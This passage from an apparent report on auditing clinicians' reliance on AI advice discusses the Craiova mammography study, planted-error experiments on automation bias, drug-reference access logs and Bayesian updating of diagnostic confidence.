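Radiologists commonly report mammograms on a scale called BI-RADS (Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System), which the American College of Radiology publishes. The residents used categories 1 to 5.

| Category | Meaning | Usual next step | Readings without AI | Readings with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | Nothing to report | Routine screening | 265 | 253 |
| **2** | A benign finding | Routine screening | 1,243 | 1,244 |
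| **3** | Probably benign, with at most a 2% chance of cancer | Another scan in about six months | 386 | 367 |
| **4** | Suspicious | Biopsy | 254 | 272 |
| **5** | At least a 95% chance of cancer | Biopsy | 82 | 94 |

The line between 3 and 4 matters most, because it usually separates women who wait for another scan from women who have a biopsy. A move from 1 to 2 changes the report but not the woman's care.

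Two breast radiologists, each with more than ten years of experience, also categorized every breast and resolved their disagreements in a joint review. Their consensus was the reference standard. Cîrlig and her co-authors did not compare it with biopsy results, so the study measures the residents' agreement with experts and cannot show whether they became better at finding cancer.

### Why the residents changed a category

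The residents changed the category in 216 readings, or 9.7%. They moved 125 of these up the scale and 91 down. In another 325 readings, they changed only their confidence.

| Reason chosen | Category changed | Only confidence changed |
|---|---|---|
| AI highlighted an overlooked finding | 79 | 18 |
| Trust in AI over initial judgment | 70 | 271 |
| Other or unclear | 67 | 36 |
| **Total** | **216** | **325** |

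The reasons for category changes seem at first to sort the residents as an auditor would want. Residents who chose the first reason resemble Dr. Brandt, who looked up the creatinine value after seeing it mentioned in the tool's advice. Those who chose the second resemble Dr. Dahl or Dr. Evans, who both followed the tool's advice instead of their own plan.

The AI's output also predicted the direction of the residents' changes. The last column of this table is all changes minus the category changes.

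| AI output | Readings | Category raised | Category lowered | Only confidence changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No findings | 1,460 | 12 | 67 | 200 |
| Low suspicion | 70 | 1 | 5 | 13 |
| Medium suspicion | 370 | 49 | 16 | 55 |
| High suspicion | 330 | 63 | 3 | 57 |

Residents changed the category in 5.4% of readings where the AI reported nothing and in 20.0% of those where it reported high suspicion. When they changed a category after a high-suspicion output, they nearly always raised it.

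The 67 readings that residents lowered after the AI reported no findings deserve the closest look. The AI gave residents nothing to check in these cases, and it had less information than they did because it did not analyse the tomosynthesis slices. If a resident first chose category 4 because of a distortion visible only on those slices, the AI's negative result was almost no evidence against that choice, and lowering the category would be inappropriate deference. The negative result was stronger evidence if the resident had been worried by a shadow that was equally visible on the ordinary mammogram. The study did not record where the residents saw their findings, so its data cannot distinguish the two situations.

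Residents changed the category more often when they had been unsure. They did so in 27.0% of readings with an initial confidence of 2 and in 3.6% of those with an initial confidence of 5. This is reasonable, since people should revise weak opinions more readily than strong ones. But as Cîrlig and colleagues point out, it also means that residents are most exposed to bad advice when they are least able to recognize it.

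### Reasons and results in separate tables

Of the 216 category changes, 131 moved the reading closer to the experts' category, 80 moved it further away and 5 left it equally far off. Exact agreement with the experts rose only from 46.6% to 47.6%, a difference that could be due to chance. The gain was larger at the threshold for biopsy. Residents initially put 72.0% of the readings that the experts considered suspicious into category 4 or 5, and 82.3% with the AI. They did not put more of the other readings into those categories. The percentages imply about 300 suspicious readings, so the increase is roughly 31 readings.

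The paper reports the residents' reasons for their changes in one table and whether they moved towards or away from the experts in another, but does not cross-tabulate the two. An auditor therefore can't use it to check whether the stated reasons help distinguish good revisions from bad ones. They would if, for example, residents who found an overlooked lesion usually moved towards the experts, while those who trusted the AI moved away as often as towards them.

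The totals alone don't show how many of the changes made for each reason were improvements. All 70 changes that residents attributed to trust in the AI could have moved towards the experts, with the other 61 improvements among the remaining 146 changes. It is also possible that none of the 70 did, because 85 changes brought no improvement. The same holds for the 79 changes that residents attributed to an overlooked finding.

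A cross-tabulation would still not show whether the residents were right to trust the AI, because the paper does not report how often BreastView's output matched the experts' view. The study also did not record whether the residents had grounds for trust comparable to Dahl's.

### When only confidence changes

Confidence-only changes were more common than category changes. Confidence fell in 57 of the 2,230 readings, so at least 268 of the 325 confidence-only changes were increases. These increases are cases of uncertainty reduction, like Dr. Adeyemi's.

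An audit that looks only at decisions would miss changes in residents' confidence, yet these can affect patients. A resident who is sure of a benign reading is less likely to show it to a supervisor or to reconsider it when a new symptom appears.

Whether a rise in confidence is warranted depends on how much more often the AI agrees with clinicians who are right than with those who are wrong. Adeyemi's confidence rose from 70% to 90%, which increased her odds from 7 to 3 to 9 to 1, a factor of about 3.9. Assuming her original 70% was sound, the rise is warranted only if the tool recommends ceftriaxone about 3.9 times as often for patients who should have it as for patients who should not. A tool that recommended it for 90% of the first group and 23% of the second would qualify. One that recommended it for 90% and 80% would justify a rise from 70% to only about 72%.

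The Craiova figures are not enough for this calculation, but they give some grounds for caution. Of the 325 confidence-only changes, 200 came after BreastView reported no findings. It did so for 146 of the 223 breasts, so a resident who had called a breast benign could expect it to agree most of the time. How strongly that agreement supported a benign reading depends on how often BreastView also reported no findings for breasts that the experts found suspicious.

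A confidence-only change leaves the reading as it was, so it cannot make that reading more accurate. It can improve only calibration, the match between how confident people are and how often they are right. A well-calibrated clinician who says she is 80% sure is right in about 80 of every 100 such cases. The AI's reassurance would improve the residents' calibration only if it raised their confidence mainly in correct readings or made up for an earlier lack of confidence.

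The study did not test this, although it had the data to do so. Residents gave a confidence score of 4 or 5 in 70.0% of readings without the AI and 81.3% with it, an increase of 250 readings. Exact agreement with the experts increased by only about 22 readings.

That contrast does not prove that the residents became overconfident. Fewer than half of their readings matched the experts' exactly, and by that standard the residents were probably too confident from the start. But about 90% were within one category of the experts' readings, and if that is close enough, the residents may have been too cautious at first. A confidence score of 4 on a five-point scale does not correspond to any particular rate of being right, so we cannot tell from it which description is correct, as we could have if the residents had given a percentage.

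### Conversations that raised confidence in wrong answers

Ong, Seo and colleagues (2026) compared confidence directly with correctness in *Success and failure of human-AI collaboration in clinical reasoning*. They gave 30 difficult published eye cases to ten ophthalmologists, ten ophthalmology residents and ten senior medical students. Participants worked on the cases both alone and in free conversation with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from 2024.

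Participants' average accuracy rose from 45% alone to 60% with the model, which scored 70% by itself. A fifth of the participants did worse with the model than without it. Participants felt more confident and less burdened when they worked with the model, whether the collaboration succeeded or failed, so they could not have used their growing confidence to tell a good consultation from a bad one.

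Greengrass (2026), in *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, adds that participants' confidence rose even when they changed a correct answer to an incorrect one or kept an incorrect one. Overall calibration worsened, and confidence rose without justification in about a third of cases. If the final answer was wrong in those cases, they would account for most of the 40% that participants got wrong with the model's help.

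Calibration can get worse while accuracy improves by 15 percentage points if confidence rises even more. Suppose a doctor is 50% sure of each of 100 answers and gets 50 right. After consulting the AI, she gets 65 right but is 85% sure of each. Her confidence, which used to match her accuracy, now exceeds it by 20 points.

An auditor who sees only that a clinician accepted the model's suggestion cannot tell whether the suggestion was correct. In these conversations, participants accepted a correct insight from the model in 92.6% of the successful collaborations and an incorrect one in 58.6% of the failures.

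Ong and colleagues also examined whether the model accepted and disputed the right things. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.92 in successful collaborations and 0.29 in failed ones. This matters for uncertainty reduction because a language model can respond to what the clinician has already said. If it just goes along with her diagnosis, its agreement is much weaker evidence that she is right than agreement from BreastView, which analysed the images without knowing what the resident had decided.

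The model helped least with the hardest cases, where clinicians most needed correction. It significantly improved accuracy on cases that more than 47% of participants had got right working alone, but not on cases that fewer than 30% had got right.

*Calibrating Reliance*, a study of AI second opinions in medical diagnosis, found a smaller gap between the gains in confidence and accuracy. Advice raised average accuracy by 2 percentage points and clinicians' confidence by 3 points on a normalized scale. Even with averages like these, an individual clinician can become more confident in her wrong answers and less confident in her correct ones.

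In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, clinicians were on average 12.25% more confident in their own diagnoses when the AI explained its output than when it gave only the output. The system also displayed how certain it was, which may have indicated how accurate it was, but this made little difference to clinicians' confidence. Their average confidence score was 7.82 when the AI was certain and 7.69 when it was not.

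### What the menu could not record

The 271 readings in which residents gave trust in the AI as the reason for a change of confidence may be weaker evidence of passive reassurance than they seem, because the wording of the menu may have produced many of them. The option was "trust in AI over initial judgment", but the resident kept the initial judgment in all 271 readings, so the reason, taken literally, does not fit the change. Cîrlig and colleagues suggest that these readings reflect passive reassurance, though they say that their study cannot confirm automation bias.

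Residents probably chose trust in the AI because no other option fitted better. Suppose a resident saw a benign cyst, read that the AI had found nothing, looked at the cyst again and felt surer. She could not choose the first option, because the AI had not highlighted a finding she had overlooked. Her remaining choices were trust in the AI and "other or unclear". Another resident might have raised her score after seeing the AI's output, without looking at the image again. Both would have chosen trust in the AI, although only the first had verified anything.

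The option also covers different motives when a resident changes the category. Residents could honestly choose it if they knew that the software performs well on a certain kind of lesion, if they were tired and copied the output, or if they feared blame for rejecting a correct warning.

Even the reason "AI highlighted an overlooked finding" is ambiguous. Residents did the second reading four weeks after the first and may have forgotten what they had seen. The record in front of them contained only a category and a confidence score, so they could not easily tell a lesion they had missed from one they had noticed and dismissed as harmless. If they had marked each finding on the image during the first reading, an auditor could check which had happened. Cîrlig and her co-authors recommend that future studies compare the AI's marks with residents' own assessments lesion by lesion.

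The residents gave reasons only for changes, so there is no record of why they changed nothing in 1,689 readings. Some residents must have considered a high-suspicion output and rejected it on good grounds, while others may not have looked at it for long. Asking for a reason only after a change also makes it slightly easier to change nothing.

The study also had no second reading without AI. Over four weeks, residents at this stage of training may have learned something about mammograms, and anyone who looks twice at a difficult image may see it differently. In 12 readings the residents raised the category although the AI had found nothing, and in 3 they lowered it although the AI had rated the image highly suspicious. The AI is unlikely to have caused these 15 changes, so some residents evidently changed their minds for other reasons. Others may have changed their minds for such reasons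 too, but in the direction of the AI's result, and then credited the AI.

The AI's advice probably had some effect, since the residents' changes matched the direction of its output, but this match does not show how large the effect was. A careful second look would also tend to raise the category of an abnormal breast and lower that of a normal one, and a reasonably accurate AI would tend to point the same way. To separate the effect of the advice from that of a second look, the researchers would have needed a group of residents who reread the images with their old scores but no AI. Penda's shadow group provided a similar comparison by showing how many red alerts cleared when nobody could see them.

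### Whether people know why they changed their minds

A better menu and a control group would not solve the problem that people often do not know what influenced them. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson made the classic case for this in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one of their studies, shoppers judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best. The pairs were identical, but 40% of shoppers chose the pair on the far right and only 12% chose the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and almost everyone denied it when the researchers suggested it.

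Nisbett and Wilson argued that people asked to explain a choice usually infer what would plausibly have caused it, much as an outside observer would, rather than finding the reason by looking inward. Their answers are right when the real cause happens to be obvious.

This makes the Craiova residents' reasons harder to interpret. A bright mark on a mammogram is an obvious reason to raise a category, so a resident influenced by the mark would probably report it correctly. But a resident who changed her mind for some other reason would probably report the mark too. Residents would rarely report less obvious influences, such as seeing their own low confidence scores from four weeks earlier.

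Auditors can test for this by showing the images, the AI's output and both readings to radiologists who did not take part, and asking them to guess each resident's reason. If the guesses matched the reported reasons very closely, the reports would add little to what an auditor could infer from the log.

Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon replied in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) that the reliability of a report depends on what researchers ask for and when. People can accurately report information they were attending to if they do so at the time or very soon afterwards. Their reports become unreliable when they have to explain their behaviour, generalize about it, or describe an influence they never noticed. On this view, researchers in the stocking study asked people for something they had no way of knowing, so the results do not discredit reports of what people were thinking.

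The reply is convincing within its limits, and it gives grounds for trusting some kinds of answer more than others. The Craiova residents gave their reasons when they made each change, which makes those reasons more credible. "I can see a small mass in the marked area" would report what the resident was attending to, and an auditor could check it against the image. "I changed the category because I trusted the AI" is an explanation, which both pairs of psychologists would distrust. The residents' menu offered only explanations. Having clinicians think aloud while they decide comes closer to Ericsson and Simon's conditions.

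Clinicians' stated trust can also differ from their behaviour. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine*, a systematic review, describes an experiment on diagnosing strep throat in which clinicians rated their trust in a familiar scoring rule at 4.95 and in two AI displays at 4.65 and 4.62. Higher agreement with the AI accompanied lower stated trust. If clinicians can follow advice they say they trust less, an auditor cannot infer deference from their answers about trust.

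The residents risked little by admitting that they had trusted the AI. A doctor whose employer reads her answers might be less willing to admit it, and could choose "overlooked finding" instead because it sounds more diligent. Greengrass warns that clinicians may withhold doubts and provisional judgments if they fear that somebody will later use the record to evaluate them. These residents attributed 63% of all changes to trust, but that share could be much lower in a hospital audit even if doctors used the software in the same way.

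A stated reason is most useful when an auditor can check it against the log. BreastView marked nothing in the 1,460 readings with no findings, so any resident who said the AI had highlighted an overlooked finding in one of them must have been mistaken. The residents changed 79 categories in those readings. The researchers could count from their existing data how many of these changes were given that reason, which would provide a minimum error rate for reasons chosen from the menu. An auditor cannot use the log to check a resident's claim that she trusted the AI, whatever the software displayed.

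## Experiments with deliberately wrong advice and records of checking

The mammography residents in Craiova usually changed their readings in the direction of the AI's output, but a careful second look at the images could have led to the same changes. When the advice is mostly right, clinicians who copy it and clinicians who weigh the evidence well will usually reach the same decisions. Researchers can tell these clinicians apart by deliberately giving them wrong advice.

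In a planted-error experiment, clinicians work on cases to which the researchers already know the answers. The researchers randomly assign each case to come with either wrong advice from the software or no advice. Tired or badly trained clinicians make mistakes in both conditions, so if clinicians do worse with the wrong advice than with none, the advice caused the difference.

Suppose researchers show 200 doctors the record of Dr. Evans's patient, whose drug allergy appears on a page that the doctors have to open. A tool recommends ceftriaxone to 100 of them, chosen at random, and the other 100 get no recommendation. If 40 doctors order ceftriaxone with the recommendation and 10 order it without, the advice caused about 30 of the 40 errors. Nobody can say which 30, but there is about a three in four chance that any one of the 40 doctors would have avoided the drug without the advice.

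If w is the error rate with wrong advice and n is the rate with no advice, then (w − n) / w estimates the share of errors made with wrong advice that were due to the advice. The true share is higher if wrong advice sometimes makes a doctor suspicious enough to open the record and avoid an error she would have made without advice.

In the prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues, this share is about 88% for safe drugs that students withheld after a false alert. It is about 37% for dangerous drugs that students missed when the software failed to flag them, because students also missed about half of the dangerous drugs with the software off. If those shares held in a hospital, an auditor could usually attribute a wrongly withheld drug to the false alert, but could not usually attribute a missed danger to the software's failure to flag it.

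### Wrong advice compared with no advice

*How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* reports an experiment on choosing antidepressants. Clinicians' average accuracy score was 0.357 without a recommendation, 0.299 with a wrong one and 0.384 with a correct one. The fall with wrong recommendations was statistically significant, but the gain with correct ones was not. The clinicians seem to have noticed little of this, since they rated the system's usefulness at 3.52 when it was right and 3.40 when it was wrong, and their confidence hardly differed between the three conditions.

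The scores also show how often a tool must be right for clinicians to do better with it than without it. If the tool is right in a share r of cases, their average accuracy is 0.384r + 0.299(1 − r), which equals the unaided score of 0.357 when r is about 0.68. For the dangerous drugs in the prescribing experiment, the break-even share is only 0.41, because correct alerts helped the students so much. A planted-error experiment can therefore find serious harm from wrong advice even if the tool does more good than harm overall.

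Clinicians' reactions to a wrong recommendation probably depend on how rare such errors are, but both figures rest on the assumption that they don't. Lyell and colleagues cite evidence that people rely more heavily on highly accurate automation and so catch fewer of its mistakes. Their software was wrong in half of the scenarios in which it was switched on, although they told the students that its alerts were highly accurate and only occasionally incorrect. A student who noticed several faulty alerts had good reason to stop trusting the rest. Prescribers whose software is nearly always right might catch fewer of its errors than these students did.

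Some researchers compare each clinician's answer after AI advice with the same clinician's unaided answer. In *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, general practitioners diagnosed skin lesions before and after seeing fictitious AI advice. When the advice was wrong, correct diagnoses fell by 24 percentage points and correct management plans by 29, while the doctors' confidence rose by 5.7 points. Like the Craiova residents, the doctors considered each case twice, but a second look alone would seldom make diagnoses so much worse. After good advice, correct diagnoses in everyday cases rose from 73.6% to 86.8%, and the second look could explain part of that improvement.

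In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. Some of the AI's findings were false, such as harmless artery variants marked as aneurysms. Each group rated scans with a false finding as unremarkable in the following number of readings:

| Readers' experience | Without AI | With the AI's false finding |
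|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19 of 30 | 7 of 30 |
| Moderately experienced | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 |
| Very experienced | 19 of 30 | 19 of 30 |

The false findings did not change the very experienced readers' total. But the 30 readings in each row came from only three people, so one unusually independent or suggestible reader could considerably affect the results.

Clinicians can also be misled when the software finds nothing. Sánchez describes a study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 sets of mammograms with and without AI, including many that the researchers had deliberately chosen because the AI made errors on them. On the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. An audit limited to recommendations that clinicians accepted would miss these cases, because the AI made no recommendation.

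### The radiologists and the twelve wrong suggestions

The best-known experiment of this kind in radiology, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), has a weaker comparison. The researchers gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to classify on the BI-RADS scale. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, which the radiologists believed was the output of a new AI product, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves. They made the first ten correct so that the system would seem credible, and made 12 of the remaining 40 wrong.

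| Readers' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The figures Sánchez reports show that the suggestions strongly influenced radiologists at every level. Diagnostic Imaging notes that the researchers did not compare these readings with readings made without AI, so the figures do not show how much harm the wrong suggestions did.

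That omission matters a lot here because radiologists often disagree about the exact category. The Craiova residents, working alone, matched their experts in only 46.6% of readings. If the inexperienced readers in this experiment would have been right half the time on their own, correct suggestions added about 30 percentage points and wrong ones took away about 30. If they would have been right 75% of the time, nearly all of the 60-point gap was harm. Very experienced readers were more accurate than inexperienced ones after wrong suggestions, perhaps because they resisted the suggestions better, or perhaps just because they were better at classifying mammograms.

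*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* also compares right and wrong advice. Radiology residents chose the correct management for breast-imaging cases in 126 of 150 assessments when a language model's estimate of cancer risk was right, and in 101 of 150 when the researchers had made it wrong. With the wrong estimates, accuracy dropped markedly among residents early in their training but stayed stable among advanced residents.

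In a randomized trial that Sánchez describes, Qazi and colleagues tested whether training protects doctors from a language model's mistakes. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. One group could consult the model's unaltered suggestions on six written cases. For the other group, the researchers inserted serious clinical errors into the suggestions for three of those cases. The second group reasoned less accurately. The course evidently did not fully protect them, but it may have reduced the errors' effect, which the trial could not measure because every physician had taken the course.

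The physicians in that trial chose whether to consult the model, so some of those assigned to the altered suggestions may never have seen an error. If so, the difference between the groups understates the effect on those who did.

An error after wrong AI advice also doesn't necessarily indicate automation bias. Sánchez cites an experiment that gave physicians the same wrong advice, attributed either to an AI or to a human expert. Their accuracy suffered to a similar extent in both cases. If Dr. Evans would have switched to ceftriaxone just as quickly on a colleague's advice, he still deferred inappropriately, but the hospital would be wrong to blame his attitude to computers.

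### Physicians who saw whether their patients recovered

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports two experiments that tested whether practising physicians stop following bad advice once they see its results.

In the first experiment, 105 physicians treated 60 fictitious patients for an invented disease. The physicians learned that an AI had classified 30 of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as less sensitive. For each patient, they decided whether to give the drug and then immediately saw whether the patient recovered. The labels were meaningless, because in both groups 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it.

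Every physician saw the labels, but the experiment could still show that the labels influenced treatment, because the physicians could see no other difference between the patients. They gave the drug to 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 56% of the others. Afterwards, they rated its effectiveness on a scale from 0 to 100, averaging 69.5 for the first group and 51 for the second. Vinas and colleagues count 50 as the right answer for both, because the drug raised the chance of recovery by 50 percentage points.

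The physicians followed the labels and so produced results that seemed to confirm them. At those treatment rates, about 19 of the 30 patients labelled highly sensitive would recover, compared with about 14 of the others, because more patients in the first group received the drug. A physician who compared the two totals would conclude that the AI had been right. She would also have left only about three patients in the first group untreated, too few to show how many recover without the drug.

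Calling this a failure to learn may be too harsh. A typical participant treated about 27 patients in one group and 17 in the other. Even with a perfect count, chance alone would have put the two recovery rates at least 15 percentage points apart about three times in ten. Her own patients could not have proved that the labels were worthless, so it was not unreasonable to keep giving the labels some weight. The average rating of 51 for the second group was almost exactly right, and the physicians overestimated the drug only for patients the AI labelled highly sensitive. In the second experiment, the drug had no effect on any patient, and the physicians failed to realize this.

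In the first experiment, neither physicians' general attitudes to AI nor their ratings of this system's reliability predicted how strongly the labels affected whom they treated. A questionnaire asking about these views would therefore not have identified the physicians who relied most on the labels.

The experiment gives auditors reason to doubt a common justification for following a tool's advice, that it has worked well for the doctor's own patients. Doctors who usually follow a tool's recommendations rarely see what would have happened if they hadn't. Dr. Dahl had better grounds for following the tool because her hospital compared its recommendations with laboratory cultures, which identify the antibiotics that act on the bacteria regardless of which one the doctor gave.

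### The drug references that students opened

Planted errors show that advice changed people's decisions, but not whether they checked the advice. *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera, 2019) re-examined the prescribing experiment for evidence of checking, using the simulated system's log of which drug references each student opened and for how long.

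The references came from a standard Australian handbook and were built into the prescribing software. A pharmacist and Lyell had made sure that each one contained clear enough information to identify the planted error. The researchers excluded the scenarios with interruptions because the interruptions came while students were looking at a reference, which left six scenarios for each of the 120 students.

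| Software | Opened the reference for the dangerous drug | Missed the danger after opening it | Missed the danger without opening it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched off | 113 of 240 | 40 of 113 (35%) | 73 of 127 (57%) |
| Correct alert | 106 of 240 | 8 of 106 (8%) | 12 of 134 (9%) |
| No alert for the dangerous drug, false alert for a safe one | 37 of 240 | 17 of 37 (46%) | 168 of 203 (83%) |

With the faulty software, students looked up the dangerous drug only a third as often as they did with no software. Those who did not look it up nearly always missed the danger. When the alert was correct, looking things up made little difference, because the alert already contained the information they needed. But students could not tell a correct alert from a false one without checking it or already knowing the drug.

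The faulty software seems to have done only part of its damage by discouraging students from opening the reference. Students missed the danger in 47% of scenarios without software and in 77% with the faulty software, an increase of 30 percentage points. If they had opened the reference as rarely as they did with the faulty software, but had otherwise made errors at the rates in the first row of the table, they would have missed the danger in 54% of scenarios. Less frequent opening would therefore account for about 7 of the 30 points. Using the error rates from the last row and the opening rate from the first gives about 12 points instead.

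The rest of the increase comes from students doing worse whether or not they opened the reference. Without software, 43% of those who did not open it still caught the dangerous drug, presumably because they already knew about it. With the faulty software, only 17% did. Some may have stopped using their own knowledge because no alert had appeared, and others may have thought they had found the problem once they removed the drug with the false alert. Lyell and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully separate these effects because they planted both errors in the same scenarios. The calculation may also understate the importance of opening the reference, because students who would normally have looked up an unfamiliar drug, but did not with the software on, would raise the error rate among those who opened nothing.

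### What the log adds to the prescription

The false alerts best show what an auditor gains from such a log. An alert appeared only when a student entered the prescription that triggered it, and students saw 227 false alerts. The prescriptions alone show that students wrongly withheld the safe drug 147 times and prescribed it 80 times, and the log divides these outcomes further.

| | Safe drug withheld | Safe drug prescribed |
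|---|---|---|
| **Reference opened** | 51 | 60 |
| **Reference not opened** | 96 | 20 |

The 96 cases at the bottom left are the closest to Dr. Evans's. In these cases, students followed a false alert although contradicting information was readily available. A few may have considered the drug unsafe anyway, as some students did without alerts.

In another 51 cases, students opened a page that contradicted the alert but still followed the alert. Someone reading only the log would think these students had been diligent, and the failed check is detectable only because the error was planted. Some students may have only glanced at the page, and others may have misunderstood it.

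The 60 cases at the top right are sound overrides, in which students apparently checked the alert and rejected it for good reason. In the remaining 20, students rejected the alert without checking it. They may have known the drug well, or they may dismiss most alerts, a habit that would have been dangerous if this alert had been correct.

The software also required students to give a reason when they overrode an alert, and Lyell and colleagues quote one who wrote, "There is not any interaction listed on the drug information". An auditor can check a reason like this against the log. If the student never opened the drug's page, the reason is false. Students who overrode correct alerts often gave reasons that an auditor could not check against the log, such as the patient's usual dose.

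A log is useful only if it records which page the clinician opened. With the faulty software, students looked up the dangerous drug in 15% of scenarios, but looked up the safe drug with the false alert in 49% of the scenarios where that alert appeared. They still checked references, but mainly for the drugs the software flagged. An auditor who asked only whether a student had opened any reference could count many of these scenarios as properly checked.

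Viewing time can mislead in the same way. When students opened references, they spent on average 34% of their time reading them with the software off, 18% with correct alerts and 27% with faulty software. They made many more mistakes with the faulty software than with the correct one, despite spending a larger share of their time on references. Among students using the faulty software, those who followed the false alert spent 24% of their time on references, compared with 30% for those who did not. That difference is too small to classify any individual student. The researchers also could not calculate the percentage for 100 of the 466 scenarios in which students opened a reference, mostly because the software had failed to record the task time.

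Lyell and colleagues consider it very likely that less checking caused more errors. The experiment does not quite prove this, because the researchers controlled who received wrong advice but not what the students looked up. More careful students may open more references and also make fewer mistakes for other reasons. A student who already suspects that an alert is false also has more reason to look up the drug. Randomly requiring some students to open the relevant page before they could sign could settle the matter. The 51 students' decisions at the top left give some reason to doubt that opening the page would prevent every error, and earlier attempts to prompt people to verify automated advice had little success.

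### Access logs in hospital records

Electronic health records also keep access logs, chiefly so that hospitals can trace who has looked at a patient's data. An entry typically records the user, the patient, the time and the screen or document opened. These logs do not capture the use of AI models, so an auditor who wants to know what a clinician did after seeing advice has to combine them with the AI system's record of when it displayed the advice, and the two systems' clocks have to agree.

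The auditor then takes each signed order and looks in the log for entries by the same clinician in the same patient's record. She also has to decide which pages could have confirmed or contradicted the advice. For ceftriaxone these would include the allergy list, and for gentamicin the creatinine results. It is best to choose these pages for each kind of order before looking at the log. Otherwise an auditor who knows the patient had an allergic reaction will tend to treat the allergy list as the only page that mattered.

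The choice of time window can reverse an auditor's conclusion about whether a doctor checked the record. If the auditor counts only pages opened between the advice and the signature, Dr. Brandt checked the creatinine value and Dr. Evans checked nothing. Dr. Dahl would also appear to have checked nothing, although she had read the whole record beforehand. If the window starts when the doctor first opens the record that day, Dahl's reading counts, but so does that of a doctor who opened the allergy list in the morning for another purpose and had forgotten it by the afternoon.

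Even with a good window, the log will miss some checks and count some page views that were not checks. A doctor may look up a drug on her phone, ask a nurse about allergies or read the results on a colleague's screen. Another may open the laboratory page to find a potassium value and never look at the creatinine below it. If a summary screen shows allergies, results and current drugs together, the log shows that the doctor opened the screen but not what she looked at. Eye tracking can help identify what she looked at, though few hospitals could use it routinely.

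A hospital can measure these errors by having observers sit with clinicians for a sample of decisions and note each time they check the advice. Suppose the log shows a relevant page view in 70% of the decisions in which observers saw a check, and in 20% of those in which they saw none. If clinicians really check the advice in 60% of decisions, the log will show a relevant view in 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 50%. Working backwards, the hospital can estimate the true rate as

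(observed rate − 0.2) / (0.7 − 0.2),

which returns 60%. The correction works for a department but not for an individual decision. In this example, more than a third of the decisions with no relevant view in the log did involve a check. The observers can also make mistakes, particularly when a clinician checks something from memory or with a glance, and clinicians may check more carefully while somebody is watching.

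Logs miss more when the evidence comes from the bedside, such as the heart murmur that Njeri heard in Nairobi. When a surgeon presses on a patient's abdomen before rejecting a diagnosis of appendicitis, there is no record of the examination unless she writes it down. Log-based audits will therefore undercount checks most in specialties that depend on physical examination. They are likely to work better for prescribing, where much of the relevant evidence is on a screen.

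Experts may also need to open fewer pages. A pharmacist who has dispensed a drug for twenty years need not look up its common interactions, and even among the students, with the software off, 54 of the 127 who did not open the relevant reference still caught the dangerous drug. An auditor who ranked clinicians by how many pages they opened could place a specialist below a nervous beginner. It is fairer to compare each clinician with herself, on similar cases with and without the advice. If she opens the allergy list before half of her antibiotic orders without advice, but before only a tenth of those that the AI recommends, her expertise does not explain the difference.

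## Measuring revisions against what the advice warranted

An auditor can tell from a log that a clinician opened the right page before signing, but not whether she gave the advice the right weight. Judging that requires knowing how far the advice should have changed her mind. If she stated her judgment as a probability, the auditor can calculate this with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence.

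### Bayes' rule and a suspected clot

Suppose a doctor thinks there is a 30% chance that her patient has a clot in the lung. A tool then flags the scan as showing one. The tool flags 90% of patients who have a clot (its sensitivity) and clears 80% of patients who don't (its specificity).

Among 1,000 patients like hers, 300 have a clot, and the tool flags 270 of them. It also flags 140 of the 700 patients without a clot. Of the 410 flagged patients, 270 have a clot, so a flag should raise the doctor's estimated probability of a clot from 30% to 66%.

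The calculation is shorter with odds:

odds after the advice = odds before the advice × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how often the tool flags patients with a clot divided by how often it flags patients without one. Here it is 0.90 / 0.20, or 4.5. A probability of 30% means odds of 3 to 7, or 0.43. Multiplying by 4.5 gives odds of 1.93, or a probability of 66%. If the tool had cleared the patient, the ratio would have been 0.10 / 0.80, or 0.125, and the doctor's estimate should have dropped to about 5%.

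Now suppose the doctor raises her estimate to 95% after the flag. Those are odds of 19 to 1, about 44 times the odds she started with, so she has treated the advice as if its likelihood ratio were 44. A tool with 90% sensitivity would need a specificity of about 98% to have a likelihood ratio that high.

If the hospital's doctors give blood thinners whenever a clot is more likely than not, a doctor who puts the probability at 66% and one who puts it at 95% will sign the same order. The difference between their estimates matters when more evidence arrives. If a further test comes back negative, with a likelihood ratio of 0.1, the first doctor's estimate drops to 16% and she stops the drug, while the second doctor's drops only to 66% and he continues it.

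### When the doctor and the tool see the same thing

The ratio of 4.5 is correct for this doctor only if the tool's accuracy doesn't depend on her own evidence. That is unlikely if her evidence comes from the same scan the tool analyzed.

Suppose the doctor would have put the chance of a clot at about 12% before she saw the scan, and a dark streak on it raised her estimate to 30%. The tool also responds to such streaks. This table shows the tool's results for 100 patients who have a clot and 100 who don't.

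| | With a clot | Flagged | Without a clot | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Streak visible** | 80 | 76 | 25 | 15 |
| **No streak visible** | 20 | 14 | 75 | 5 |
| **All patients** | 100 | 90 | 100 | 20 |

The bottom row gives the sensitivity and specificity a developer would report. But this patient has a streak, and among such patients the tool flags 95% of those with a clot and 60% of those without. The likelihood ratio is therefore only about 1.6, which warrants raising the probability of a clot from 30% to 40%. A doctor who raises it to 66% has counted the streak twice and will treat a patient she should not treat under the hospital's rule. If the tool only detected streaks, its flag would add no information and she should stay at 30%.

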